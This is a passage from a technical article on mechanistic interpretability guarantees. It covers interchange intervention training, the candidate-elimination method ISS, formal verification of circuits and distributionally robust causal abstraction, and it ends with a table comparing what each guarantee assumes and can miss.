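This failure would not occur if the list included a candidate in which the pointer unit has no effect. ISS would then have to set that unit to test the candidate, which would reveal the bypass. For a network trained by IIT, the list should include rivals that training could plausibly have produced, such as the bird network that follows the overall look of the photograph whenever both sites conflict with it. ISS would then have to swap both sites together to rule out that rival. But researchers can list only the rivals they have thought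 of, and the theorem cannot be used to rule out any others.

### Covering a continuous range

Sampling leaves gaps between the tested inputs, and a tiny change to an image can alter a network's answer. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, fill these gaps with verification software, which tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous range. They apply it to circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the software to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every image within a set distance of the given images.

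They also verify that a circuit still matches the full network when the rest of the network changes. The image stays fixed, while the activations outside the circuit range over all the values they can take on a continuous set of inputs. This is a stronger test than the one in strict IIT, which replaces those activations with values from a sample. On the image networks they tested, circuits that sampling methods had found stopped matching the full network after even tiny changes.

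A proof that a circuit matches a network on every input may not identify the network's mechanism. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units whose combined output always equals x₂. One unit copies x₂. Another copies x₁, and a third records whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true; combining these two in the same way also gives x₂. Both circuits match the full network on all four possible inputs, so testing inputs cannot distinguish them.

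### Allowing for changed conditions

A certificate for marsh photographs may not hold in a forest. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, try to build some allowance for such changes into the abstraction itself. They call the distribution of a model's background conditions its environment. Their method, DiRoCA, learns a map from a detailed causal model to a simpler one by solving

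min over maps T of [ max over environments near the observed one of (average error over interventions) ].

"Near" means within a radius measured by a version of the earth mover's distance. Training alternates between changing the environment to make the map's error as large as possible and changing the map to reduce that error. A radius of zero gives ordinary training on the observed environment. The method reduces error in the worst nearby environment, but it averages that error over interventions, so one intervention can still have a large error.

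Felekis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable radius will include the true environment with high probability. They also prove an upper limit on the learned map's error anywhere within that radius. But the radius required by the first proof shrinks very slowly as the number of samples grows. With d variables, where d is more than 2, halving the radius takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples. That is 64 times as many for six variables, and about 34 million times for a block of 25 activations like those in the grid-navigation network.

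They tested the method on simulated systems, battery-manufacturing data and images of coloured digits, adding noise to the test data. On the noisy digits, the average error was 215.0 with the radius their theorem prescribes, 48.2 with a radius chosen because it performed best, and 470.7 with the best competing method. In a lung-cancer simulation where some interventions were matched to the wrong ones in the simpler model, the prescribed radius gave an error of 459.1, worse than the 305.5 from training with no allowance for change. The radius chosen for its performance gave 304.1. That radius was larger than the prescribed one, so the first proof still applies to it. On the digits, the best-performing radius was only about a third of the prescribed one, and the proof does not show that it is large enough.

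DiRoCA also does not yet certify a network trained by IIT. It learns only linear maps, and it requires the causal graphs of both models and the correspondence between their interventions. It relates models of data to each other, and its experiments did not test whether a trained network uses an assigned site.

The guarantees differ in what they assume and in the failures they can miss:

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it covers | What it can miss |
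|---|---|---|---|
| Zero IIT loss | The loss includes every possible pair of inputs | Labels after every swap of one aligned variable | Effects of unaligned parts, and swaps of several variables |
| Hoeffding bound | Fresh random tests, with the number fixed in advance | Average failure rate over the declared inputs and interventions | Rare swaps that always fail, and anything outside the declared distribution |
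| Bound for repeated checking | Fresh random tests, reweighted if the evaluator targets failures | The same average, whenever testing stops | Rare swaps that always fail, and anything outside the declared distribution |
| Elimination by ISS | The true mechanism is among the candidates, and the network's answers are accurate | Every allowed intervention within the radius, for one image | Mistakes that all candidates share, and interventions beyond the radius |
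| Formal verification of a circuit | The software can complete the proof for that network | Every input or replacement value in a continuous range | Other circuits that match equally well, and values outside the range |
| Distributionally robust abstraction | A linear map, known causal graphs and known matching interventions | Average error over interventions in the worst nearby environment | Large errors on single interventions, and more distant environments |
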